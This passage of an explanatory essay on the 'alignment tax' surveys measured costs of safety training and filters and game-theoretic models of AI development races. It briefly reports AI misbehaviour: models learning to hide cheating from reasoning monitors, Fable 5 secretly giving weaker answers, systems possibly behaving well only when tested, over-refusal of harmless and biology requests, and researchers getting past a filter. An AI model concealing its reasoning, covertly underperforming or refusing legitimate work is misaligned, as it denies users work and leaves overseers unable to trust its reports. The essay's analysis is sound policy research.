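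Relations between the United States and China were at least friendly enough for talks to continue. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (Korea Times, 2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, and that their armed forces had held talks in November on crisis communications and avoiding dangerous encounters. By then, the two governments had announced no limits on training AI systems and no agreement letting either country inspect the other's chips.

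## How large the measured taxes are

Leads, laws and treaties matter in this debate because developers may not want to accept the alignment tax. If the tax is close to zero, careful developers are at almost no disadvantage to reckless ones, and most of the dispute is resolved. Measured taxes range from below zero to a loss of about two-thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests.

### Early results and model size

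*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and her colleagues at Anthropic, reported one of the first measurements of an alignment tax. They tried a method that took very little effort, which was to place a long text of conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before every request. This made small models worse at programming tests and large ones somewhat better.

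Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2022 after training models on human preferences. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes the company's report that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability, while larger ones gained. The company explained that behaving well is just another skill, and large models can learn a new skill without forgetting much of what they already know.

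OpenAI's InstructGPT, also from 2022, did worse than GPT-3 on some tests, as Leike described. But people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The computing a model needs for each word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the aligned model produced the preferred answers with less than 1% of the computing. By that measure, the tax was about −99%. The small model contained no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was trained to follow instructions, whereas GPT-3 often just continued the user's text.

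In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20%. Long Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, reported that training the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), or 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. If Leike's guess is right, most of the development tax was people's work rather than computing.

These results suggested that the alignment tax is small, and smaller still for larger models. But they mostly concern training a model to be helpful. Training it to refuse dangerous requests is a better test, because a careless rival could skip that training.

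### Safety training and reasoning ability

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of teaching such a model to refuse harmful requests. They used s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Learning to reason had raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%.

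Huang and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 safety examples from one of two sets. Each DirectRefusal example has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before the refusal. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8% but also cut the average reasoning score to 32.5%, lower than before the model had learned to reason. SafeChain left the score at 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

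The training itself took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so a developer who looked only at training compute would have thought safety required almost no resources.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss on it is only three more wrong answers. DirectRefusal's effect is much too large to be chance, since the score on a 500-problem mathematics test fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. A likely cause is that the examples taught the model to think briefly about everything.

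A large tax doesn't guarantee much safety. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another model, LIMO32B, its score on the science test fell by eight points while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Later researchers have reduced the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the remedies available then, such as averaging a model's parameters from before and after alignment, still left a slight loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability because other models wrote the safety examples in a different style. They had the model reword each example before training on it, and kept the original if the new version was too long or contained commentary.

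Xie and colleagues tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal reduced its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the reworded examples reduced it only to 48.7%. Rewording prevented about 77% of the loss, but it also lowered the share of safe answers on three tests from 99.5% to 96.3%. They also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already identify harmful requests.

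In November 2026 Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claimed to have eliminated the tax on reasoning. At each step of training, they work out one change to the model's parameters that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two partly oppose each other, so that s·r is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change:

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

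If a model has only two parameters, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−3, 4), the first component of s would undo the improvement in reasoning. Removing it leaves s′ = (0, 4), which is four-fifths as long as s and no longer reduces reasoning. Strictly, this protection holds only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning that the developer includes in the training.

The scores support most of the claim. Across five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, the score of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters improved slightly. The full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 85.3% on a test of general knowledge, down from 86.6%.

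However, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmless requests much more often, with its average rate across three tests rising from 4.7% to 22.3%. The rate had been 47.7% before Sun and colleagues added training on harmless examples. The tests consist largely of harmless requests that look dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. But much of the tax had shifted from lower reasoning scores to wrongful refusals, which many developers might not test for.

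The size of the loss also depends on the model. Both groups trained models on a set of safety examples called STAR-1. In Xie's experiment, s1.1-7B lost 17 points, while in Sun's, the DeepSeek model of similar size lost only four. The groups used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but a developer can't assume that the tax measured for a method on one model will apply to another.

### Filters around the model

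Developers can use a second AI system to block dangerous conversations without changing the first model's abilities. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to stop people from getting help with chemical weapons. More than 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards were blocked with the filters, compared with 14% without the filters. The filters required 23.7% more computing and raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

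A year later, Anthropic had made them much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain that the filters now work in two stages. A cheap filter checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. If the cheap filter costs f per conversation, the expensive one costs e, and a share p of conversations goes to the second stage, then:

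average cost = f + p × e

In one version, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed 10% of conversations on to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of what running the second filter on every conversation would take. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple calculation on signals the main model has already produced. It uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of conversations, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

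According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the original system. The drop is only about 32% when compared with the 0.073% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues list for their own copy of the older system. The saving in computing is well supported, and a company could hardly lose a market because of a 1% increase.

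An average of one refusal in 2,000 requests can still be a heavy tax on a few customers. If all the refusals went to customers who together send 1% of requests, 5% of their requests would be refused.

Biologists have fared much worse. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it believed could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company initially sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model instead. Two months later, a better filter cut these substitutions by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The company acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

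Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more accurate filter would delay the model by weeks or months. It avoided this delay tax by blocking nearly everything, which imposed a performance tax close to the maximum on biologists.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. By the release of Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic was running such checks on every request to its latest Opus models. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a web page or an old file can trigger one even if the user has asked for nothing suspicious.

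A more accurate safeguard can give similar protection for a smaller tax. *BioFirewall* (2026) compared how three Claude models responded to a set of 844 biological records, some describing toxins and others harmless:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless records refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8, but nearly six times as many harmless records. Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, so its users lost no harmless records, but refusals gave them no protection.

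### Keeping the reasoning readable

A reasoning model's written reasoning can reveal that the model plans to cheat or deceive someone, but only if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI researchers have described two drawbacks of keeping the written reasoning accurate in this way.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the model's written reasoning, and called the resulting disadvantage a "monitorability tax". Developers who follow this advice can't train the reasoning to be polite or free of dangerous details, so they may have to hide it from customers or pay for another model to write a summary fit to show them.

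The other measured tax is extra computing. Melody Guan and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a smaller model which reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but needs more computing overall. For example, if the smaller model uses a quarter as much computing per word but writes six times as many words, it uses 6 × ¼, or 1.5 times, as much computing in total, which is a tax of 50%. Customers may also wait longer for an answer.

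Keeping reasoning readable sacrifices fairly little while the most capable models already reason in words. If someone finds a much more efficient way for models to reason without words, developers who refuse to use it will give up the whole gain in efficiency.

The measured costs of alignment differ widely, even within one form of the tax:

| Form of tax | What it applies to | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
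| Performance | Reasoning score of s1.1-32B | From 63.4% to 56.3% or 32.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| Performance | Reasoning score of s1.1-7B | From 57.8% to 18.5%, or to 48.7% with reworded examples | Xie and colleagues |
| Performance | General score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | From 65.5% to 64.8% | Sun and colleagues |
| Performance | The same DeepSeek model's refusals of harmless requests | From 4.7% to 22.3% | Sun and colleagues |
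| Performance | First constitutional classifiers | 23.7% more computing, 0.38 points more refusals | Sharma and colleagues |
| Performance | Later constitutional classifiers | About 1% more computing, 0.05% of harmless requests refused | Anthropic |
| Performance | Readable reasoning | More computing for the same ability; the amount varies | OpenAI researchers |
| Development | InstructGPT | 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost (a guess) | *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* |
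| Development | Fable 5's safeguards | Twice as many staff in the month before launch | Anthropic |
| Time | Aligning a pretrained model | Nine months for GPT-3, later three | *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* |
| Time | A more accurate biology filter for Fable 5 | Weeks or months, which Anthropic avoided by blocking more | Anthropic |

### Whether alignment pays for itself

Some people think the best alignment methods will have a negative tax, meaning that developers will use them because they make better products. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that all the leading companies train their models on human preferences. Researchers developed this method partly to make models safer, but companies that care little about safety use it too, because customers much prefer the results.

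*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay by the company AE Studio, compares alignment to solar power. The price of solar panels fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and people who don't care about the climate now buy them to save money. The essay lists ten studies in which methods related to alignment also improved performance. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions instead of copying correct ones, and it became better at mathematics.

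If such methods were enough to make powerful AI safe, the argument that competition punishes careful developers would largely fail, because even a reckless company would have to align its systems to keep its customers.

As with InstructGPT, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a raw model completes 50 tasks out of 100, training it to be helpful raises this to 80, and adding safeguards then lowers it to 76. The aligned model completes 26 more tasks than the raw one, but four fewer than a rival's model trained only to be helpful. One reader objected similarly to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, arguing that a company would probably get a more capable model if it told its raters to reward only helpfulness.

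Another reader pointed out that money spent on alignment could have paid for something else. If $10 million of alignment research improves a product by two points, and $10 million of ordinary research would improve it by five, the company has still given up three points. A third reader said that alignment research can make AI more useful on average even if the easiest safe system remains harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. Competition with reckless developers depends on that difference in difficulty.

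AE Studio concedes in a footnote to its essay that the methods it lists are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems. These methods mostly improve qualities that customers can see, such as following instructions, giving correct answers and being pleasant to talk to. Companies also have good reason to pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete their files or leak their secrets, because they would suffer the damage themselves.

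Protection against a rare catastrophe is much harder to sell. Suppose a safeguard prevents a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The safeguard is worth $100 million a year, or about one cent per person on Earth. A customer who loses $20 a year to wrongful refusals would save money by switching to a model without the safeguard, even though the world might be worse off. The customer will also notice every refusal but will probably never know if the safeguard prevented a disaster.

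The AI model Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI, and Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash within hours of its release. Critics objected especially to the secrecy, because they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them that it wouldn't. This suggests that a developer can reduce the commercial damage by being open about its restrictions, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay extra for them.

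### Systems that people cannot evaluate

In all these measurements, researchers had some way to recognise a good result. Mathematics tests have answer keys, and Anthropic's filters learned from examples of what they should block. Developers won't have this advantage when an AI system does work that no person can check. They will then need new methods, as Leike warned, so we can infer little about the future tax from the falling tax of today's methods.

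The results on model size are also inconclusive. Larger models often lose less performance from alignment, but they may also do more work that people can't evaluate. This could raise their alignment tax even if teaching them to refuse a request adds nothing to it.

The most relevant experiment is probably *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong, and measured how much of GPT-4's ability survived:

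share recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (full score − weak model's score)

The full score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the full score is 90%, and the strong model scores 78% under the weak model's supervision, then it has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the weak score and the full score, or 60%. The developer has lost the other 12 points because the supervisor was weak.

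With an improved method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. That is much better than its supervisor, but still a loss of most of a model generation. The method recovered far less of GPT-4's ability when the task was to predict which answers people would prefer, which a developer needs to do to align a model the way OpenAI aligned InstructGPT. The experiment measured lost ability, not safety, and a weak model's mistakes may differ from people's.

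A better measurement would compare safety as well. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, proposed a suitable arrangement in 2021, which she called sandwiching. The AI system knows more than the people supervising it but less than a group of specialists, who can check the results afterwards. To turn this into a measurement of the alignment tax, researchers could:

1. Choose work that specialists can judge but the supervisors can't, such as finding subtle flaws in a large computer program.
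2. Train one system in the cheapest way that satisfies the supervisors, and another with the alignment method.
3. Ask the specialists to score both systems for usefulness and for serious errors or deception that the supervisors missed.
4. Add up the extra computing, labour and time that the aligned system needs to be as useful as the other one.
5. Repeat the experiment with supervisors who know less and less compared with the system.

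The last step matters most for predicting the future. If the tax rises from 5% to 6% and then 7% as the supervisors fall further behind, the method may remain practical for some time, but if it rises from 5% to 20% and then 80%, developers will need another method before they build much more capable systems. Researchers would still have to guess how the tax grows once the systems surpass the specialists too. The measured tax would also be too low if a system behaved well only in the specialists' tests.

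## What theory says about how much safety rivals will buy

Even if researchers could measure the alignment tax exactly, they would still need to know how much of it competing developers will accept. Each developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do, so economists and political scientists have studied the question with game theory. Their models are very simple, and some produce opposite results because their assumptions differ.

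### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

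A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work safely with a probability of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. The trailing team is indifferent between these when:

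s − D = (1 − e)s

Solving for s gives:

s = D / e

The leader chooses this level, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Any more safety would let the trailing team overtake it, and any less would add risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The trailing team could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but it values the leader's success half as much as its own, so a 20% chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 40% chance that the leader succeeds. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

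Complete safety costs one point of score in this model. If it cost t points instead, the leader would choose:

s = D / (t × e)

Halving the tax therefore helps as much as doubling the lead. In the example, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8 if t falls to 0.5, and to 1 if t falls to 0.4. But if the teams are level, D is 0, so the winner's safety is also 0, however small the tax. This is an extreme version of Christiano's strict position, since equal rivals would use a method only if it had no tax.

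### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide each team's capability, which can be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

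| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and such a team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

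Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the danger. Disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a small extra chance of winning by cutting corners. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety sharply. However, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when everyone's capability is known and 56% when each team knows only its own.

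The race can leave every team worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff in the same model. For two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1, the payoff is 0.29 each, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe. A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. It could lower enmity by making teams mind a rival's success less. In the table, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the danger for two informed teams from 42% to 23%.

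### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is small. Real races depend partly on luck, such as which research idea works. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* varies how decisive a small lead is, and concludes that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive.

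A standard formula for an uncertain race between two teams is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. A team that leads by 0.1 in score has a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50.

We can put this formula into Armstrong's model to see what happens when two teams have the same capability. Each team stops cutting its safety when the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. This happens at:

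s = 2 / (m × enmity)

With an enmity of 0.5, the teams choose a safety level of 0.8 when m is 5, but only 0.08 when m is 50. Equal rivals abandon safety completely only when the smallest advantage guarantees victory, so the most pessimistic result in Armstrong's model depends heavily on that assumption.

The result about information also depends on how decisive the race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same research, finds that public information is often safer than private information when races are less decisive. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from teams that discover they are close.

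Emery and colleagues also object to the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let losers cause one too, the risk rises. Losers tend to be less capable teams that have cut more corners, and each team has less reason to be careful if its own precautions determine only part of the total risk. Their version is closer to the argument that a single careless developer can endanger everyone.

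Other researchers assume that carelessness does more harm to the developer responsible. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety save money and move faster, but they alone bear the risk of a setback. This assumption fits an accident that ruins one company much better than a loss of control that affects the whole world.

People may cut corners even when they bear the risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices raised a participant's own chance of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, so a taste for risk alone could not explain their behaviour. The stakes in a laboratory game are far smaller than in AI development, but the finding suggests that rivals can provoke careful developers into acting recklessly.

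A longer lead may not help against a very hostile rival either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the weaker one waits until it catches up. In this model, according to Emery and colleagues, a larger performance gap lowers the risk of disaster when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a larger lead never makes the winner less safe.

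### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Research that reduces the alignment tax doesn't necessarily make AI systems safer. Drivers who feel protected by seatbelts may drive faster, an effect known as risk compensation, and AI developers may respond similarly to better safety methods. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova et al., 2022) provides an interactive tool for exploring this problem.

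Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how a safety breakthrough could fail to reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose a system with a performance of 100 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a new method halves this to 10%. If companies use the method to build systems with a performance of 130, and this raises the chance back to 20%, they have traded all the extra safety for performance. None has gained an advantage over the others, because each had to keep up with its rivals.

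If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, a new safety method reduces risk because they can't easily use it to get more performance. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that a small safety improvement may do the most good among reckless companies, because more careful ones still have room to increase their performance. A safety breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only under assumptions so restrictive that Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

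Cheaper computing power can have mixed effects too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. They use a number, θ, for how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by k, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by:

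k^(α − θβ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with more computing power. Suppose both are 0.5, and a developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 9 to 1). If it doubles its spending on both safety and performance, that chance rises to about 91% when θ is 0.5, but falls to about 86% when θ is 2. If developers are identical, making computing power more expensive therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

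A subsidy to one developer can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy lets a developer move so far ahead that it can be very safe. But a moderate subsidy to a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because the developer's lead is too small to relieve the pressure to compete.

### Choosing how fast to go

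Developers can also make AI safer by taking longer to develop it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how quickly three competing laboratories would go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main example, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

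In the model, a laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. For laboratories under the common rule, a reduction of about 0.25 percentage points is sufficient. A racing laboratory demands about 8.3 points, made up as follows:

| Reason to hurry | Reduction in danger needed to justify a month |
|---|---|
| Profits are worth more if they come sooner | 0.25 points |
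| The laboratory ignores the danger to its rivals' profits | 0.50 points |
| An earlier finish improves its chance of winning the market | 7.50 points |

These points measure cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the danger is small. They suggest the prize matters far more than impatience. However, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then chose a value for the importance of arriving first that made the laboratories race at the speed he had assumed. The model therefore shows what could explain such a race, but isn't evidence that real laboratories are in one.

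The laboratories in Gan's model also engage in risk compensation. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and no laboratory changes speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by using 61% of their computing power to make AI more capable, up from 50%, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the improvement. On these assumptions, better alignment methods are still well worth having, but a speed limit would help far more.

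Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful that firms can restrain themselves without a government. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate outside their control, and the risk of disaster begins when either firm's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

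The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' maximum speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. Two limits on the hazard, or rate of disaster, separate the possible outcomes:

lower limit = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper limit = (1 − g)α

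Below the lower limit, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. Above the upper limit, constant racing is unstable because a leader would do better to slow down for a while. Between the limits, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of the firms' maximum speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

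Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because firms that wait for it give up less progress. This is the opposite of risk compensation, and it supports Christiano's view that a lower tax makes coordination easier. But the model leaves out one of the main temptations in a race, which is to cut spending on safety research in order to move faster.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. When firms can hide their latest models until release, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they cannot retaliate. Information about a rival's progress can therefore be dangerous in a race with no agreement, but it is essential to enforcing one. This is a good reason for Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators into every company.

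In Gan's model, the race would end if every laboratory immediately published all its discoveries about making AI more capable. Nobody could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real laboratories would publish late and keep some research secret, and that foreign rivals could use whatever the laboratories published.

### Why developers might race for something they would rather nobody built

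Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that with enough firms in the market, companies keep racing even when they expect to end up worse off than if nobody built the technology. For example, suppose a company gains 100 from winning and loses 100 in a disaster, whether or not it took part. If two equal companies race, the chance of disaster is 60%, and if one stays out, it is 50%. Each company then expects to lose less by racing than by staying out, though both would be better off if neither built the technology.

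A company that stays out can expect a payoff of −50. If it races, it has a 20% chance of winning safely, and its expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −40. Racing is better for each company than staying out, although both would get 0 if nobody raced. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests this could help explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars to build it.

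Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that more firms make the race riskier because each puts more of its resources into speed. A year earlier, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) concluded instead that having at least two competitors creates the danger, but that additional ones make everyone less reckless. In that model, the most reckless competitor still determines which levels of recklessness can last, which is bad for a careful company with even one careless rival. The two models share an author but differ on whether adding competitors helps, so it would be unwise to base a policy of merging AI companies on either alone.

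Competition can also make companies wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantages of being first can lead companies to release AI too early, but that some may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. The second effect should be strongest when a company can observe a rival's mistakes without being harmed by them, so it offers little reassurance if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe for everyone.

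The models also differ on whether a single company can slow the race. In the University of Chicago's account, rivals should slow down too if one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's main example, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one laboratory, and they respond only partially to a large one. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a laboratory's value, rivals might speed up. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds every laboratory.

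### What a developer would pay and what society would pay

A developer has some selfish reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy it. But it gains nothing from its own precautions if somebody else causes the disaster anyway. Suppose a developer would be worth V without a disaster, a safeguard reduces its own risk by r, and other developers have a probability q of causing a disaster. The most it should pay for the safeguard in advance is:

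gain = (1 − q) × r × V

If a safeguard cuts the developer's own risk by 5 percentage points and there is a 50% chance that others cause a disaster, the developer gains 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5% of its value. A company worth $1 trillion would pay at most $25 billion for the safeguard. If the company would also be likely to lose a large part of its market by using it, it would probably pay nothing.

A developer pays a development tax whether or not the world survives, but a performance tax mostly reduces future profits, which the developer would lose in a disaster anyway. If a safeguard cuts the developer's own risk from 10% to 5%, the developer would give up as much as 5.3% of those profits, because a 95% chance of about 94.7% of the profits is worth the same as a 90% chance of all of them. Other developers' risk doesn't affect this figure, because it reduces the expected profits by the same proportion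 with or without the safeguard.

Society gains much more than the company does from the same safeguard. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worthwhile. If the disaster would kill everyone, the safeguard reduces each person's chance of death by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $250,000 at that value. For about 340 million Americans, the total is $85 trillion, 3,400 times what the company would pay.

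This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The agencies' figure is based on much smaller risks, and $250,000 is about three years of American output per person, so people couldn't pay that much at once. A company's managers and shareholders would also die in the disaster, and may care about more than the share price. But even if society's gain were a hundred times smaller, it would still be 34 times the company's.

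Jones uses the same value of life to estimate what society should spend. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He leaves out future generations and any value from longer or richer lives that AI makes possible.

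With these values, his condition for the best share of GDP to spend each year, x, becomes roughly:

e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

Here e is again the mathematical constant. The 4.23 means that the first dollar of spending yields about $4.23 in benefits. Each further dollar reduces the risk by less and forces people to give up consumption they value more. The two sides are equal when x is about 0.158, so society should spend 15.8% of GDP, or around $13,400 per American, each year for ten years.

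The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best share falls to 8.3%. Below about 0.24%, the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit, so society should spend nothing. Jones also tried many random combinations of values, with an initial risk of up to 2%. The average result was more than 8% of GDP, and in most cases it was worth spending at least 1%. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact figure.

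Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, and this may be the weakest part of the estimate. Jones's figure also covers other dangers, such as someone using AI to design a virus, so only part of the money would go towards the alignment tax. But his conclusion doesn't require unusual moral views. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special concern for the distant future, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

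If Jones is even roughly right, a government could afford to pay a substantial alignment tax on developers' behalf, but it would have to be careful how it paid. In Jensen's model, developers can use cheaper computing power to improve performance, and a moderate subsidy to a fairly careful company may increase the danger. A government would do better to pay for specific safety work that it can check, or to subsidize only companies that also accept a limit on speed.

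## How developers have behaved when safety was costly

In Armstrong's model of an AI race, developers with equal capabilities take no safety precautions. Real frontier developers have nearly equal capabilities, but they have behaved somewhat better. Since 2022 they have loosened some of their safety promises because of competition, but they have also interrupted training and held back finished models while rivals continued.

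### DALL·E 2 and its less restricted rivals

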